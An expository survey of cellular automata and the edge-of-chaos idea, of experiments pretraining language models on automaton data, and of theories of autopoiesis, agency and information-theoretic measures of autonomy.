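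With seven-cell neighbourhoods, a rule's table has 2⁷ = 128 entries, and Packard could write each rule as a string of 128 bits. He searched for good rules with a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection:

1. Generate a population of random rules, spread evenly over all values of λ.
2. Run each rule on a set of random starting rows, and score it by the fraction of cells that end in the correct state.
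3. Discard the rules with the lowest scores.
4. Replace them with new rules, made by joining parts of two surviving strings and flipping a few bits at random.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Packard located the transitions by measuring how fast a small difference between two starting rows spreads, and found critical regions around λ = 0.23 and λ = 0.83. After 100 generations, the evolved rules had clustered around those two values. Packard concluded that when a task demands complex computation, evolution tends to select rules near the transition to chaos.

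### The 1993 repetition

Mitchell and colleagues ran a similar experiment and got a very different result. They couldn't obtain all of Packard's settings, so they chose values that seemed reasonable and checked that small changes to them made no qualitative difference. Their rows had 149 cells, and each cell again responded to three neighbours on either side. In every generation, the genetic algorithm tested 100 rules on 300 starting rows, kept the best 50 unchanged and bred 50 new ones. They ran it 30 times, for 100 generations each time.

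The rules in the final populations clustered around λ values of 0.43 and 0.57, about four times closer to the centre than Packard's. None had a λ near 0.23 or 0.83.

A symmetry in the task explains why good rules should have λ near 0.5. Swapping all the 0s and 1s in a starting row also swaps the correct answer, so a good rule can't favour either state. If λ is well below 0.5, most of the rule's entries lead to 0, so it will remove 1s from some rows that have a small majority of 1s. Once the 1s fall below half, a rule that otherwise worked correctly would wrongly turn the whole row to 0s. The same reasoning applies in reverse when λ is above 0.5. This argument is informal, but it is supported by a rule that the mathematicians Gacs, Kurdyumov and Levin had designed for other purposes. That rule, which Packard himself had cited, does this task well, with a score of about 0.98, and its λ is exactly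 0.5.

The clustering is weaker evidence than the symmetry argument, because far more rule tables have a λ near 0.5 than near 0.23. When Mitchell and colleagues let rules survive at random, most of the population still drifted to a λ near 0.5 within ten generations.

Only selection produced the two peaks on either side of λ = 0.5. In each run, the population settled on one of two strategies. A typical rule with λ around 0.41 turned most of the row to 0s unless it contained a large block of 1s, which then grew to fill the row. Rules with λ above 0.5 did the reverse. This works fairly often because a large block of 1s is more likely in a row with a majority of 1s. The best evolved rules scored about 0.95, but they did much worse on rows of 599 or 999 cells, where even the minority state often forms large blocks.

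Mitchell and colleagues never found out why Packard's rules clustered where they did. They suspected the cause was unpublished features of his program, including a much higher mutation rate and regular additions of new random rules. Packard also didn't report how well the rules in his two clusters performed, so those rules may not have been good at the task.

### What λ leaves out

λ counts how many entries lead away from rest, but ignores which ones they are. This matters a great deal in small tables. Below are the majority rule and three others, which Wolfram numbered by reading the outputs as a binary number:

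```
neighbourhood   111 110 101 100 011 010 001 000
majority         1   1   1   0   1   0   0   0    freezes
rule 15          0   0   0   0   1   1   1   1    repeats
rule 30          0   0   0   1   1   1   1   0    chaotic
rule 54          0   0   1   1   0   1   1   0    complex
```

All four rules have λ = 0.5. In Bedau's variants of Conway's game, λ also doesn't track the passage from order to chaos. The variant that spreads into a mess would have the highest λ if it did, but it has the lowest, at 0.11. The variant that collapses has 0.22, and Conway's own rule has 0.27.

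Langton knew that λ works poorly for small tables and restricted his own survey to tables with at least 1,024 entries, so he could fairly object that Packard's 128-entry rules were not a good test. But λ had problems in his larger tables too. Rules with the same intermediate λ varied widely in entropy, different tables reached the transition at different values, and many jumped from order to chaos without a complex stage between them. λ describes the average behaviour of many random rules, so it is a poor guide to a rule that evolution or an engineer has selected for a task.

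Researchers still use λ to label rules. *CellARC* (2025), a reasoning test built from cellular automata, classes rules with λ up to 0.4 as ordered, those between 0.4 and 0.5 as "edge of chaos", and those above 0.5 as chaotic. By these cut-offs, all four rules in the table above count as edge of chaos.

### What the repetition refuted

If Langton and Packard meant that any rule capable of complex computation must have a λ near a critical value, the Gacs–Kurdyumov–Levin rule is a counterexample. Packard's experiment no longer supports the weaker claim that evolution tends to favour such values. Mitchell and colleagues noted that they had not disproved every connection between computation and phase transitions.

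There are reasons to keep the question open. Langton was mostly interested in whether a rule can support a universal computer from a specially prepared starting state. Packard's task requires the right answer from every starting state, so a rule that suits one purpose could be useless for the other. Langton also cites Crutchfield's work on the logistic map, a simple equation that becomes chaotic as one of its parameters rises. In that system, the memory needed to recognise the output was greatest between complete order and complete randomness.

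Other evidence counts against a strict boundary. Hanson and Crutchfield developed filters that remove the regular background from patterns that look random, and sometimes found moving particles underneath. A rule that looks chaotic, and scores as chaotic on Langton's statistics, could therefore be carrying signals. Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that the capacity for universal computation matters much in nature, since a natural system is very unlikely to begin in the carefully engineered state that such computation requires.

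### Training neural networks on automata

Recent experiments have instead tested whether a neural network learns more from data that lies between order and chaos. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained separate copies of the language model GPT-2, each on one three-cell, two-state rule. Each copy was trained to predict a later row from a sequence of earlier ones. The researchers then froze the main body of each network and retrained only its input and output layers on new tasks, including puzzles with changing shapes, chess moves and the game of Nim.

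Networks trained on more complex data generally did better. The correlation between performance and Lempel–Ziv complexity, which measures how hard data is to compress, was 0.73 for easy puzzles, 0.39 for hard ones, 0.44 for chess and 0.63 for Nim. Performance on the puzzles meant learning speed, since most networks eventually reached nearly perfect accuracy. Networks trained on class 4 rules did best at chess. Some trained on chaotic rules, such as 105, 146 and 150, did poorly on the hard puzzles and chess, and Zhang and colleagues inferred that there is a "sweet spot" of complexity.

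The results are better evidence that complexity helps than that a balance between order and chaos is best. Classes 3 and 4 both beat classes 1 and 2 on average, so the case for a decline at the chaotic end depends heavily on a few rules. Even under these rules, which Zhang and colleagues suggest were too random to predict, each row follows exactly from the one before. Under rule 150, for example, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells are 1, and otherwise becomes 0. The paper also cites Mitchell and colleagues as finding that rules near the edge of chaos are more capable, but they argued the opposite.

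Chaos is a more serious obstacle when the network has to predict many steps at once. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell automaton after 48 steps. The models quickly mastered rule 15, learned almost nothing from rule 30, and improved slowly on rule 54, which contained much more structure that a learner with limited computing power could extract. This fits the idea of a middle ground between order and chaos, at least for these three rules. λ is the same for all three, so it could not have identified that middle ground.

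Later researchers used automata to prepare language models for ordinary text. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reused Zhang and colleagues' training setup for rule 110, and *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) included the same rule among several artificial tasks. Other researchers draw on a much larger set of rules. As *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) notes, many of these produce only fixed patterns or noise, so researchers often generate rules with small random neural networks, which makes some kinds of rule more likely than others.

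In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models on 164 million tokens (the units a model reads) of automaton data, and then on text. This lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 4 to 6% in their main comparisons. The best level of complexity in the automaton data depended on the later training data. Models later trained on web text did best after automaton data that a standard program could compress to no less than half its size, while models later trained on computer code did best after data that compressed to 30–40% of its size. Web text is also harder to compress than code, so the best automaton data seems to be the kind that resembles the later task, and there is no single best point between order and chaos.

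Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced a 5.4% improvement from automaton training, then changed the networks' random starting values. Models with and without automaton training both improved, but those without it improved more, and the gap closed. When both used the same total computation, training on automata never gave better text prediction than training on text alone, even when the text had to be repeated. When automaton training was added to a fixed amount of text, it still helped with 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, but not with 1 billion.

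*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result. Artificial data still improved scores on other tests in models with up to 7 billion parameters. However, the experiments relied mainly on sequences of brackets, and automata were only one of five kinds of preparation. The gains came only from tasks that made models better at retrieving something from much earlier in a text, which suggests that this skill matters more than complexity in general.

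*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained small models to track a list as items were added and removed. Each removal took the newest item in one version of the task and the oldest in the other. The first version made models better at questions that need several dependent steps, while the second left them worse than models without this training. The input sequences were identical in both versions, so a general measure of complexity would barely distinguish them.

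## Autonomy as self-production

One tradition in theoretical biology treats a system as autonomous only if its own activity produces and maintains it, and holds that its aims arise from that activity. Froese and Di Paolo (2008), in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, call this constitutive autonomy. A pattern on a grid may be able to run any program and still lack this kind of autonomy, because it does nothing to keep itself in existence. Engineers use the word more loosely, calling a robot autonomous because nobody is steering it.

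### Cells and factories

The tradition's central concept comes from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who called it autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making". Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components, where the components

- take part in the processes that produced them, and
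- make the network a distinct unit in the space where it exists.

Their example is the living cell. Its enzymes help make more enzymes and the fatty molecules of the membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes close enough together to keep reacting. The cell constantly replaces its molecules, but it remains the same cell as long as this network of reactions continues.

A car factory turns steel into cars. The cars don't build other cars or repair the factory, and the factory's walls and machines were made elsewhere. Varela, Maturana and Uribe call systems that make something other than themselves allopoietic. Their own example is the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. It contains proteins that other ribosomes made, but the processes that assemble it are not the ones it carries out.

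The definition does not require reproduction, because an individual must exist before it can be reproduced. Sterile animals such as mules can therefore meet it. Von Neumann's automaton poses a problem for this account because it builds complete copies of itself but never replaces any part of its own body.

### The 1974 model

The 1974 paper also describes a computer model of a minimal autopoietic system. Many substrate particles and a few catalysts move at random on a square grid, under three main rules:

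1. **Production:** when two neighbouring substrate particles are next to a catalyst, they can combine into one link. The catalyst is unchanged and can make at most one link per step.
2. **Bonding:** links that meet can join into unbranched chains, with no bend sharper than a right angle. Bonded links stop moving.
3. **Decay:** at every step, each link has a small chance of breaking down into substrate.

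Substrate can pass through a chain, but catalysts and free links can't. Now and then a chain closes around a catalyst and forms something like a cell. In this sketch, `*` is the catalyst, `L` a bonded link and `f` a free one, and the dots are substrate or empty space.

```
closed wall       a link decays     repaired
. . L L L . .     . . L . L . .     . . L L L . .
. L . . . L .     . L . f . L .     . L . . . L .
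. L . * . L .     . L . * . L .     . L . * . L .
. L . . . L .     . L . . . L .     . L . . . L .
. . L L L . .     . . L L L . .     . . L L L . .
```

Substrate seeps in through the wall, and the catalyst turns it into links. The wall keeps these links inside, so when part of it decays, one of them may drift into the gap and bond there, repairing the wall.

Repair is slow because it depends on random movement. The model produced lasting enclosures only when each link's chance of decaying was below about 0.01 per step. At 0.01, a wall of 12 links loses one about every eight steps. Longer walls break more often, which limits how large an enclosure can grow.

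The catalyst never wears out, and nothing in the model produces it. The paper's six-step test for autopoiesis allows this if the component is permanently needed to produce the others. This exception is generous, since a real cell has to make its own enzymes.

When McMullin reviewed the algorithm in 1997 to program it again, he found significant discrepancies between the published rules and the published results. McMullin and Varela then discovered that the paper had left out an essential rule, which they recovered only by studying unpublished source code for an early version. The rule, called chain-based bond inhibition, stops free links from bonding to one another near an existing chain. Without it, the links inside the enclosure join up, stop moving and can't reach a gap in the wall.

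With the rule restored, the new program produced autopoietic enclosures that formed spontaneously and persisted, so the original result stands. But the 1974 paper's list of the properties its particles needed (specific interactions, linkage, mobility and decay) was incomplete. The definition of autopoiesis didn't reveal the omission, because it describes what a self-producing system is like but includes little about what a chemistry must contain for one to appear.

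### Is a glider self-producing?

Varela and his colleagues designed their particles to form cells. Conway did not design the Game of Life for this purpose, so finding self-production in it would be more surprising. *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (Beer, 2004) examines the glider as a possible case.

In Beer's analysis, a process is one application of Conway's rule to a cell and its eight neighbours. It can switch the centre cell on, switch it off, keep it on or keep it off. The result helps determine which processes occur nearby at the next step. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul traced all these dependencies for a glider in any surroundings it can survive, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*. They found 352 processes with 5,912 links between them. Thirty-two lead to nothing further in the glider and belong to "waste" that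 it sheds as it moves. The other 320 form a closed network, in which each process depends on others and helps bring others about. If the dead cells around the five live ones count as a boundary, the network produces that too.

Beer and colleagues also worked out exactly when a glider dies. They considered a patch of 78 cells, large enough for a glider and the surroundings that affect its next step. About 1.44 × 10¹⁷ arrangements of the patch have a glider in the middle, and the glider survives the next step in about 1.83 × 10¹⁴ of them, or one in 786.

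This partly solves a problem with Kolchinsky and Wolpert's account of semantic information, in which the scientist has to choose what counts as survival. McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2026), in *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology*, report that computer models of cells have the same weakness. The modeller assumes that the cell exists and then decides what kills it, such as oxygen falling below some threshold. A glider's limits, by contrast, follow from the rule of the grid. Some choice remains, because Beer and colleagues count any disruption of the network as death. The limits would be different if a glider that broke up and immediately re-formed counted as the same one.

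Gliders form easily but rarely last long in crowded surroundings. If each cell starts live with probability p, the chance of finding a glider at a given place is 16p⁵(1 − p)¹⁷, since a glider has 16 possible forms, each with 5 live cells and 17 dead ones. The chance is highest at p = 5/22, where a 100 by 100 grid starts with about one glider on average. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer found that almost all of these first gliders die at once. New ones form from other patterns, and for a wide range of starting densities their number peaks after about 60 steps, then falls towards zero over several thousand.

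The main objection to calling gliders autopoietic is that they don't really make anything. *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology* (Bich and Arnellos, 2012) argues that autopoiesis needs components that transform one another as molecules do, so a system of fixed parts that only change state can't be autopoietic. The paper is criticising an attempt to read autopoiesis through Ashby's work on machines, but the argument applies equally to the glider, because the cells of the grid are there before the glider arrives and remain after it has gone.

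The 1974 model seems to pass this test only within its simulated world, where particles combine and break down. In the computer's memory, both models consist of fixed storage cells that change state. Anyone who accepts the 1974 model is judging it by the events in its own world, and so needs a reason not to count switching on a cell in Conway's world as making something.

Varela, Maturana and Uribe accepted such worlds, writing that self-maintenance is the same phenomenon whether the components are molecules or symbols on a grid. They also claimed that every autopoietic system is alive, which would mean that their program contained living things. Beer avoids this conclusion by reserving "living" for autopoietic systems in the physical world. The 2025 paper *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* also treats it as established that autopoietic entities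 can exist in computational media. Calling these entities autopoietic seems reasonable, as long as nobody infers that they are alive.

### Precariousness and adaptivity

A glider on an otherwise empty grid continues forever without any supply of energy or material. Beer notes that it would need a flow of both in a more realistic physics, and has tried versions of the game that are closer to this. In one, a pattern that would normally collapse survives because the experimenter keeps a single cell switched on.

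Later authors made this kind of dependence part of the definition of autonomy. They call a system precarious if it would fall apart once its own activity stopped. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) distinguish three kinds of fragility. Roughly, systemic fragility is the risk that the whole disintegrates, processual fragility is the dependence of each process on the others, and thermodynamic fragility is the tendency to run down without a supply of energy. A glider in the standard Game of Life has the first two but not the third.

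Enaction is an approach to cognition that grew out of Maturana and Varela's work and treats thinking as something living beings do to stay alive. *The Enactive Approach to Habits* cites an enactive definition in which the processes of an autonomous system "actively generate and sustain an identity under precarious circumstances".

Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that autopoiesis alone doesn't explain how one situation could be worse than another for a system that is still alive, because a system either keeps its organisation or loses it. He added adaptivity, the capacity to respond differently depending on whether the system is heading towards the limits of its survival or away from them, and to turn back before reaching them. *Pregnant Agencies* explains why an organism constantly has to do this. The organism must be open enough to take in what it needs and closed enough to remain distinct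 from its surroundings, and too much of either would destroy it.

Adaptivity is a further requirement, because a system can survive disturbances without regulating anything. Some surroundings deflect a glider without destroying it, but it doesn't steer away from danger. Beer and colleagues point out that it has no access to some of the cells that determine whether it survives.

### Closure of constraints

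*Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition* describes a system as closed when each of its processes is both a condition for the others and an effect of them. Organisms that are closed in this sense still take in food and give off heat all the time. To reconcile closure with this exchange, Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio separated what flows through an organism from what directs the flow in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (2015).

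They define a constraint as something that changes a process but is not changed by it over the time the process takes. An enzyme speeds up a reaction and comes out intact, though over hours or days it wears out and the cell has to replace it. A set of constraints is closed if each one depends on at least one other for its upkeep and helps maintain at least one other. For example, the heart pumps the blood that keeps the lungs alive, and the lungs supply the oxygen that keeps the heart alive. The blood and oxygen are part of the flow, and the organism can exchange them with its surroundings without losing its closure.

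*Life as Plasmas* (Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) traces the physical version of this idea to Stuart Kauffman's work-constraint cycle, in which constraints channel energy into work and the work rebuilds the constraints. A steam engine has only the first half of this cycle. Its cylinder channels expanding steam into useful work, but none of that work repairs the cylinder.

### A flame, a thermostat and a bacterium

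In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde combined several of these ideas into a definition. An agent is an autonomous organisation that regulates its exchanges with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. It has to meet three conditions, which Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, also use to separate autonomous agents from automated ones:

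- **Individuality:** the system's own activity makes it a distinct thing, so an observer doesn't have to decide where it begins and ends.
- **Asymmetry:** the system is a source of what happens between it and its surroundings, and is not only pushed about by them.
- **Normativity:** the system regulates what it does by a standard that it can meet or fail to meet, and the standard comes from its own needs.

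The table compares how three familiar systems do on these conditions and the earlier ones.

| Condition | Candle flame | Thermostat | Bacterium swimming towards sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precariousness | Yes | No | Yes |
| Closure of constraints | No | No | Yes |
| Adaptivity | No | No | Yes |
| Individuality | Weak | No | Yes |
| Asymmetry | Slight | Yes | Yes |
| Normativity | No | Borrowed from its user | Yes |

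*The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons* explains that a candle flame's heat vaporises the wax and sets up a current that brings in oxygen and removes waste gases. These processes keep the flame hot enough to go on burning. But the flame doesn't make the wick, and it burns in the same way whether the candle is new or nearly finished. Hinrichs and colleagues adopt the philosopher Mark Bickhard's idea that a flame maintains itself but can't change how it does so.

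The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in a straight line for about a second, tumbles to face a random new direction, and swims again. When the concentration of sugar is rising, it tumbles less often, so it makes longer runs towards the food. The food supports the metabolism that rebuilds its enzymes, membrane and swimming machinery.

Like the bacterium, the thermostat compares a measurement with a standard and acts on the difference. But its user chose the temperature, and the thermostat remains intact if the room freezes. The two therefore differ in the purpose of their regulation rather than its sophistication.

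The bacterium does not have to detect its own approaching death. *E. coli* even swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food. Beer and colleagues cite work showing that a system can stay viable by sensing a good enough substitute for what matters, though this may make its behaviour more fragile. This sensibly weakens Di Paolo's condition, since few organisms would meet it if they had to sense the limit of their viability directly.

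Deriving norms from survival is more open to challenge. Many cells destroy themselves by apoptosis, which McShaffrey and colleagues describe as a process in which a cell uses dedicated machinery to digest itself in an orderly way, without provoking the immune system. Biologists regard this as the machinery working properly, but it would be a malfunction if a cell's only standard were its own survival. Defenders can reply that the relevant individual is the whole animal, which benefits when the cell dies. This works for a cell in a human body, but a salmon that dies after spawning isn't part of a larger animal. To cover the salmon, the standard would have to include reproduction, which Maturana and Varela had deliberately left out.

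### Rosen's argument that organisms are not computable

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen gave the best-known argument that no program can fully capture an organism. His argument starts from a model of how a cell maintains its own machinery.

Let A be the materials that a cell takes in, B the products it makes from them, and f the metabolism that turns A into B. Enzymes wear out, so the cell also needs a repair process, Φ, which uses the products B to make new f. But Φ wears out too. If another process replaced Φ, that process would also need replacing, and so on without end. Rosen avoided this regress by showing that, under certain mathematical conditions, the products B can themselves make new Φ.

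Everything in the cell that makes something is itself made in the cell, although the raw materials come from outside. Rosen called this closure to efficient causation, after Aristotle's term for whatever brings a thing about. The 1974 model lacks this closure because nothing in it makes the catalyst.

*Computational Realizations of Living Systems* (Chu and Ho, 2007) summarises the argument in Rosen's book *Life Itself* (1991) roughly as follows. Rosen's class of "mechanisms" includes Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

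1. Suppose that an organism is closed to efficient causation and is also a mechanism.
2. If something is a mechanism, taking it apart in a model is the exact reverse of putting it together.
3. If something is a mechanism, it has a largest model, which contains everything that anyone could know about it.
4. A system that meets both these conditions can't have a largest model that includes the closed loop.
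5. So the organism is not a mechanism, and a program can be at most a partial model of it.

Chu and Ho reject both general claims about mechanisms. They treat a model as a way of sorting a system's states by some measurement, and prove that for any finite system with more than three states, analysis and synthesis are not exact opposites. With two coins, for example, one observer can record the first coin and another the second, and together they identify which of the four states the pair is in. For synthesis to reverse this analysis, the four states would have to be divided into two groups, with the first coin never varying in one group and the second never varying in the other, which is impossible.

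A supporter of Rosen could question the definition of synthesis used here, which combines two systems by pooling their states. Two dice have 36 joint states, but pooling the six states of each die gives only 12. But Chu and Ho meant to follow Rosen's own usage, so the problem may come from Rosen.

Chu and Ho's objection to the largest model doesn't depend on this definition. They imagine a cellular automaton set up to work as a Turing machine, and a second automaton with the same rule but a random starting pattern. The most detailed model of the possible states is the same for both, yet almost certainly only the first automaton is working as a Turing machine. So either the most detailed model leaves out this difference, or Rosen's diagram of a Turing machine does not describe a real property of it. Either option undermines his proof. Chu and Ho conclude that his theorem is unproven, but allow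 that it may still be true.

Aloisius Louie, a former student of Rosen's, had already replied to an earlier paper by Chu and Ho. In *A Living System Must Have Noncomputable Models* (2007), he argued that they had used the wrong definition of a mechanism. For Rosen, something is a mechanism only if all its models are computable, so one uncomputable model is enough to show that an organism isn't a mechanism. Rosen's argument therefore depends on whether a closed loop of makers is uncomputable. Its circularity doesn't prove that it is, since programmers routinely write functions that refer to themselves.

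Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart went further in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation* (2009) by writing Rosen's closure in the lambda calculus, a formal language that can express any computation. They concluded that a computer could in principle simulate closure, but left open whether other properties of organisms would prevent simulation. Rosen's supporters can dispute the translation into lambda calculus, but closure alone no longer seems enough to show that organisms can't be simulated.

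### Uses that nobody can list

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Kauffman argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that organisms can do something no algorithm can. Their argument concerns affordances, the opportunities and obstacles an agent finds in its surroundings.

1. To reach their goals, organisms find new uses for the things around them.
2. Nobody can list every use of an object in advance. The uses depend on goals and circumstances, have no natural order, and can't be deduced from one another.
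3. An algorithm can work only with possibilities that somebody defined beforehand.
4. So organisms can find genuinely new uses and algorithms can't.

They imagine a robot that has to open coconuts and has only an engine block, which it has been using as a paperweight. The robot might bump into the block and record that the block is hard and sharp. But they argue that its program would give it no way to know that these were the properties to look for. They conclude that algorithms cannot achieve artificial general intelligence.

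A computationalist, who thinks that minds work by computation, can agree that there is no complete list of an object's uses but deny that a program needs one. Nobody can list every English sentence either, yet a short set of grammatical rules can generate sentences that nobody has written. The robot could try hitting the coconut with whatever it can lift, and remember what worked. It would then find a use for the engine block even though nobody had defined "nutcracker" as a possibility. Language models also suggest uses for objects that no programmer listed.

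Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could reply that language models draw on uses described in human writing, and that a computer's possible states are fixed from the start. The first point is fair, though people also learn most uses from one another. The second proves less than it seems to, because fixing the possible states of a computer's memory doesn't identify the useful ones, just as fixing the alphabet doesn't produce a list of good novels.

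The argument works only if there is a use that some organism could find and no program could. The lack of a complete list of uses doesn't show that there is one, because organisms don't find every use either. The robot example is more persuasive about where goals come from. The robot has the goal of opening coconuts only because its designers wanted them opened, and finding a clever way to open them would not change where that goal came from.

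### Simulating autonomy and having it

Rosen claims that programs can't fully simulate organisms, as do Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman. Other writers accept that a perfect simulation might be possible but deny that it would be autonomous. If a program reproduced everything a cell does, including how it builds and repairs itself, Rosen would be wrong. But the program still might not be autonomous, because Pattee's distinction between simulation and realisation would apply to it.

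Current simulations don't settle even the first claim. McShaffrey and colleagues note that "whole-cell" models combine many detailed parts but still assume that the cell exists, so they don't show a cell producing itself from its chemistry.

Hinrichs and colleagues defend the second claim with an example from physics. In a dusty plasma, an ionised gas containing tiny solid grains, the grains can form helical structures. The structures channel the flow of plasma, and the flow holds the grains together. If the flow stops, the structures dissolve at once. A simulation of the same plasma can be paused for a year and restarted, so Hinrichs and colleagues argue that nothing is at stake for it. They don't claim that the plasma is alive, and add that in the laboratory it depends on an outside power supply.

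But pausing is a poor test of autonomy. McShaffrey and colleagues mention dormant organisms that have almost no metabolism but can still be revived. Pausing a simulation also stops its entire world, so within the simulation the plasma's flow is never interrupted. If someone switched off only the flow and let the simulation run, the simulated structures would fall apart too.

A better test is whether the system's activity helps maintain the physical things it depends on. The bacterium passes because its swimming brings it food, which it uses to rebuild itself. A simulated bacterium fails because, like Langton's loop, it does nothing to obtain the electricity it runs on. It could pass if it controlled a robot that found its own energy and replaced its own worn parts, including its processors. The whole robot would then be the autonomous system, and the program would be part of it, much as a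 genome is part of a cell.

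## Measuring autonomy with information theory

Deciding whether a system maintains itself requires detailed knowledge of how it works. In *Autonomy*, Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) proposed a measure of autonomy that, in its basic form, needs only a record of how a system and its environment change. They start from the idea that an autonomous system, rather than its surroundings, determines its next state. They tried the measure on simple automata, a moving agent, gliders and the 1974 model of autopoiesis.

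### Four quantities

Let V(t) be the state of the system at step t, and E(t) the state of its environment. A vertical bar means "given", so H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains about X once we know Y, and I(X;Y | Z) is the mutual information between X and Y once we know Z.

- **Predictive information** is how much the system's state reveals about its next state: I(V(t−1); V(t)).
- **Autonomy, A,** is the same dependence for someone who knows the last m states of the environment: A = I(V(t−1); V(t) | E(t−1), …, E(t−m)).
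- **Information flow** is what the environment adds for someone who knows the system's state: J = I(V(t); E(t−1) | V(t−1)).
- **Non-trivial closure** is predictive information minus A.

A street lamp with a light sensor shows why predictive information isn't enough to measure autonomy. The lamp's future is predictable only because the sun's is. The measure A is zero for the lamp, because its earlier state adds nothing to the prediction once we know how light it was outside.

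A system is informationally closed if J is zero. An isolated system is trivially closed because nothing from the environment reaches it. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) shows that non-trivial closure equals I(V(t); E(t−1)) − J when m is 1. It is therefore high when the system's state matches its environment so well that the environment gives it no new information. Some researchers treat this as a sign that the system contains a model of its environment.

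### Four one-bit systems

The table applies these measures to systems with a single bit of memory, which is equally likely to start as 0 or 1. "Random phase" means the alternating signal is also equally likely to start as 0 or 1. Exclusive-or gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so in the last row the bit flips when the coin shows 1 and otherwise stays the same. All values are in bits.

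| What the bit does | Predictive information | A | Flow | Non-trivial closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a fair coin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Copies an alternating signal of random phase | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flips itself each step | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Combines its state with a fair coin by exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In the last row, the coin determines whether the bit flips. Knowing only the bit's present state therefore doesn't help predict the next one, so predictive information is 0. Knowing only the coin leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state. Learning the bit's present state as well removes that uncertainty, so A is 1.

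The measures differ on which bits are autonomous. Predictive information is higher for the second and third, A is higher for the third and fourth, and non-trivial closure is higher for the second alone. The flipping bit has the maximum score on both predictive information and A, and no information flows into it from outside. Yet all it does is alternate between two states. It has no aims and needs to do nothing to keep going. The measures capture how far a system determines its own states, which is only one part of autonomy.

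The exclusive-or bit gets the highest possible A even though its behaviour looks as random as the coin's. Bertschinger and colleagues call such cases synergetic and recognised that they cause trouble, because neither the system nor the environment alone determines the result. Krakauer and colleagues expect non-trivial closure to be high where an organism and its environment interact synergetically, as in a colony, but their formula makes it negative for exclusive-or, their standard example of synergy.

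### Observing and intervening

A is reliable when the system can't affect its environment. If it can, the environment's past may contain traces of what the system did, and A then subtracts the system's own influence. Suppose a bit and a lamp always show opposite values:

```
step   0  1  2  3
bit    0  1  0  1
lamp   1  0  1  0
```

This record would result if either the lamp flips itself and the bit copies it one step later, or the bit flips itself and the lamp copies the bit. A is 0 in both cases, because anyone who has seen the lamp can predict the bit. Bertschinger and colleagues recommend using predictive information instead when the system fully controls its environment, which would give the bit a score of 1. But we can't tell from the record whether the bit controls the lamp.

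An experimenter could find out whether the bit copies the lamp or flips itself by forcing the bit to 0 at step 1. If it copies the lamp, it is 0 again at step 2 and back on schedule. If it flips itself, it becomes 1 at step 2 and stays on a new schedule, and the lamp changes to match. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore also define a causal version of their measure, for cases where researchers know how the system and the environment interact.

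*Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) proves that this limit applies to any measure calculated from the record alone. In one example, each cell of an automaton holds two bits. Under one rule nothing ever changes, and under another every cell's second bit moves one place to the right at each step. If all the second bits start as 0, nothing changes under either rule, but a change to one pattern would eventually reach another only under the second rule.

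Doubrovinski's paper also proves that knowing which interventions have an effect, and where, isn't enough. Two rules can carry the same moving pattern and respond in the same places, while one preserves every change made to the pattern and the other reduces each cell's contents to a single bit, so a measure has to count how much information arrives. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 formulated the definitions and proved the results under Doubrovinski's direction.

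### Integrated information and the yeast cell cycle

Effective information, the measure behind causal emergence, is a causal version of predictive information because an experimenter sets the starting states. A bit that flips at every step scores 1. Two such bits treated as one system score 2, even if nothing connects them.

Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi and others developed as a theory of consciousness, excludes such pairs. Its main quantity, Φ (phi), measures how much a system's parts constrain one another as a whole:

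1. For the system's current state, work out how each element, and each combination of elements, limits the possible past and future states.
2. Cut the connections from one part of the system to the rest, and work this out again.
3. Find the cut that makes the least difference. Φ is the size of that difference.

The two distant bits have a Φ of 0 because a cut between them changes nothing. Any network whose signals run only one way also has a Φ of 0, because a cut in the return direction removes nothing.

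*How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems* (Marshall, Kim and colleagues, 2017) applies this to a model of how fission yeast divides. The model has nine proteins, each present or absent, which switch one another on and off. Of its 512 possible states, 378 lead to the state that represents completed division. The normal cycle passes through nine states. One protein sends signals but receives none, so the paper analyses the other eight as a possible whole.

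In the final state, these eight proteins had a Φ of 0.431, higher than that of any smaller group. They contained 49 irreducible mechanisms, 41 of which involved two or more proteins acting together. The eight also formed an integrated whole in every other state of the cycle except one, where Φ was undefined because only the outside signal could have caused that state.

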